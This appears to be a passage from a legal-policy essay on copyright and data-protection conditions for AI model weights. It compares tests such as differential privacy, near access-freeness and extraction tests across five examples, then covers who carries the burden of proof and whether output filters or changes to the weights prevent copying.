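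Recovering a short fact can also be much easier than recovering a text. Someone who has the weights and knows all but the last four digits of a phone number can calculate the probability of each of the 10,000 possible endings and choose the most probable. There are far too many possible 50-token passages to check this way. The same weights could therefore fail the anonymity test for a phone number and pass an equivalent test for a novel.

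The remedies may need to differ as well. Hacker would generally let people forbid the use of their personal data but would pay authors based on outputs. Payment suits a publisher that sells licences, but it is a poor substitute for a share-alike licensor's requirement that others share their work too.

### The tests applied to five examples

In the table, "free" means a licence using that test would exempt the result from the conditions on the data. The recovery column adapts the EDPB's test to licensed records and works. The derived-data column uses the commercial terms that forbid recovering or replacing the data.

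| Example | Differential privacy | Near access-freeness | Recovery by reasonable means | Straightforward extraction | Derived-data terms | Do the tests disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact average of many records | Not free | Not designed for this | Free | Free | Usually free | Yes |
| A straight line fitted to 100 points | Not free | Not designed for this | Free | Free | Free unless its forecasts replace the data | Yes |
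| A table of every ten-word sequence in a set of novels | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free | No |
| A network overfitted to print one program | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free | No |
| A large language model with ordinary training | Not free | Not free if it recites any work | Not free for works that an expert could recover | Not free for works that are easy to obtain | Not free if it reveals or replaces the data | Yes |

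The average and the straight line fail differential privacy only because they are exact. Nobody can recover a record from either on its own, so it would be odd to treat them as copies of the data. Differential privacy is therefore too strict to be a general definition of a free result.

Whether the word-sequence table passes depends on its settings. If it includes only sequences that occur at least 40 times, as Google's table does, it passes the recovery test for an obscure novel. It still fails the differential privacy test, because one extra record can raise a sequence's count from 39 to 40 and so add that sequence to the table.

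The overfitted network is the easy case, and Bommarito's model of the Linux kernel fails every test.

Large language models produce the most disagreement. Llama 3.1 70B fails every applicable test for a *Harry Potter* book, but it passes the straightforward extraction test for memorised passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that hardly anyone could obtain.

Differential privacy is not always the strictest test. A model like VaultGemma satisfies it for each training sequence, but that guarantee would not rule out reproducing a song that appears on hundreds of websites. A licensor who accepted the guarantee without asking how often the work appeared in the training data could be worse off than one who ran a simple extraction test.

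Of these tests, the recovery test suits copyright conditions on published weights best, provided that it covers recognisable parts of a work as well as exact copies. Its main weakness is that the result can change when someone finds a better extraction method. Differential privacy can partly make up for this, because its limit also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Who should have to prove it

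A copyright claimant ordinarily has to prove copying. GEMA did so by obtaining lyrics from ChatGPT, but Getty could not show that its photographs were in the weights. Data protection law puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to the EDPB, a developer who calls a model anonymous must document the claim, including the results of attacks on the model and a comparison of the amount of training data with the number of parameters. If a data protection authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

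The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. A photographer with 300 pictures in a collection of a million usually cannot see how often each picture appeared in training or, if the model is closed, examine its weights. The developer can do both. But nobody can prove that a model contains no protected expression from any of a million works. The EDPB notes that passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. Requiring complete proof would amount to a ban on training with licensed works, at least for small developers.

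A fair division of the burden of proof would give each side the part it can do more easily. The licensor would first show that the work was in the training data, or that the model produces something very similar. The developer would then have to disclose how often the work appeared and what tests it ran. This disclosure would be most useful for closed models, since a licensor can test open weights without the developer's help.

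Cohen proposes a simpler rule for deciding who should pay when a user unwittingly copies a work. The model's provider would pay if the work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could settle this by examining the dataset, without reconstructing what the user was thinking. The rule would also give providers a reason to remove duplicates. It is a proposal for what the law should be, and it assumes the provider used differential privacy.

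A claim of differential privacy also needs checking. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating such claims and gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified. A licensor should ask for the values of ε and δ, what counts as one record, and how many records may contain the same work. Without the last two, a licensor who is told that ε = 2 can tell very little about how well a popular song is protected.

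### Filters and changes to the weights

A developer can try to prevent copying by changing what the model learns or by blocking what it produces. Removing duplicates and training with differential privacy affect the weights, while a filter only checks each answer before the user sees it. Near access-freeness can also work as a filter. In one version, the system draws an answer, compares its probability under the main model with its probability under the safe models, and draws again if the ratio is too high.

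Output filters can count as evidence about a service that people reach only through a website. The EDPB accepts that measures applied to outputs may make users less likely to obtain personal data through prompts. But it notes that these measures may do nothing to prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model, and it requires authorities to consider such access.

A test for distributed weights should therefore ignore filters, since recipients can run the model without them. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose weights encode its entire training set could satisfy their test if its outputs never resembled the copyrighted works. They were concerned with what users receive and set aside the question of copies in the weights. That question matters here because, if a developer published both models produced by their data-splitting method, anyone could run the first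 alone to get poem A or the second alone to get poem B.

If a model stays on the developer's servers, how much a filter helps depends on the licence condition. If a reliable filter prevents users from ever seeing a memorised poem, the company has a good argument that it has not shared the poem and so need not give credit. The filter helps much less with a non-commercial condition because, in the Munich court's view, the copy in the weights still needs a licence.
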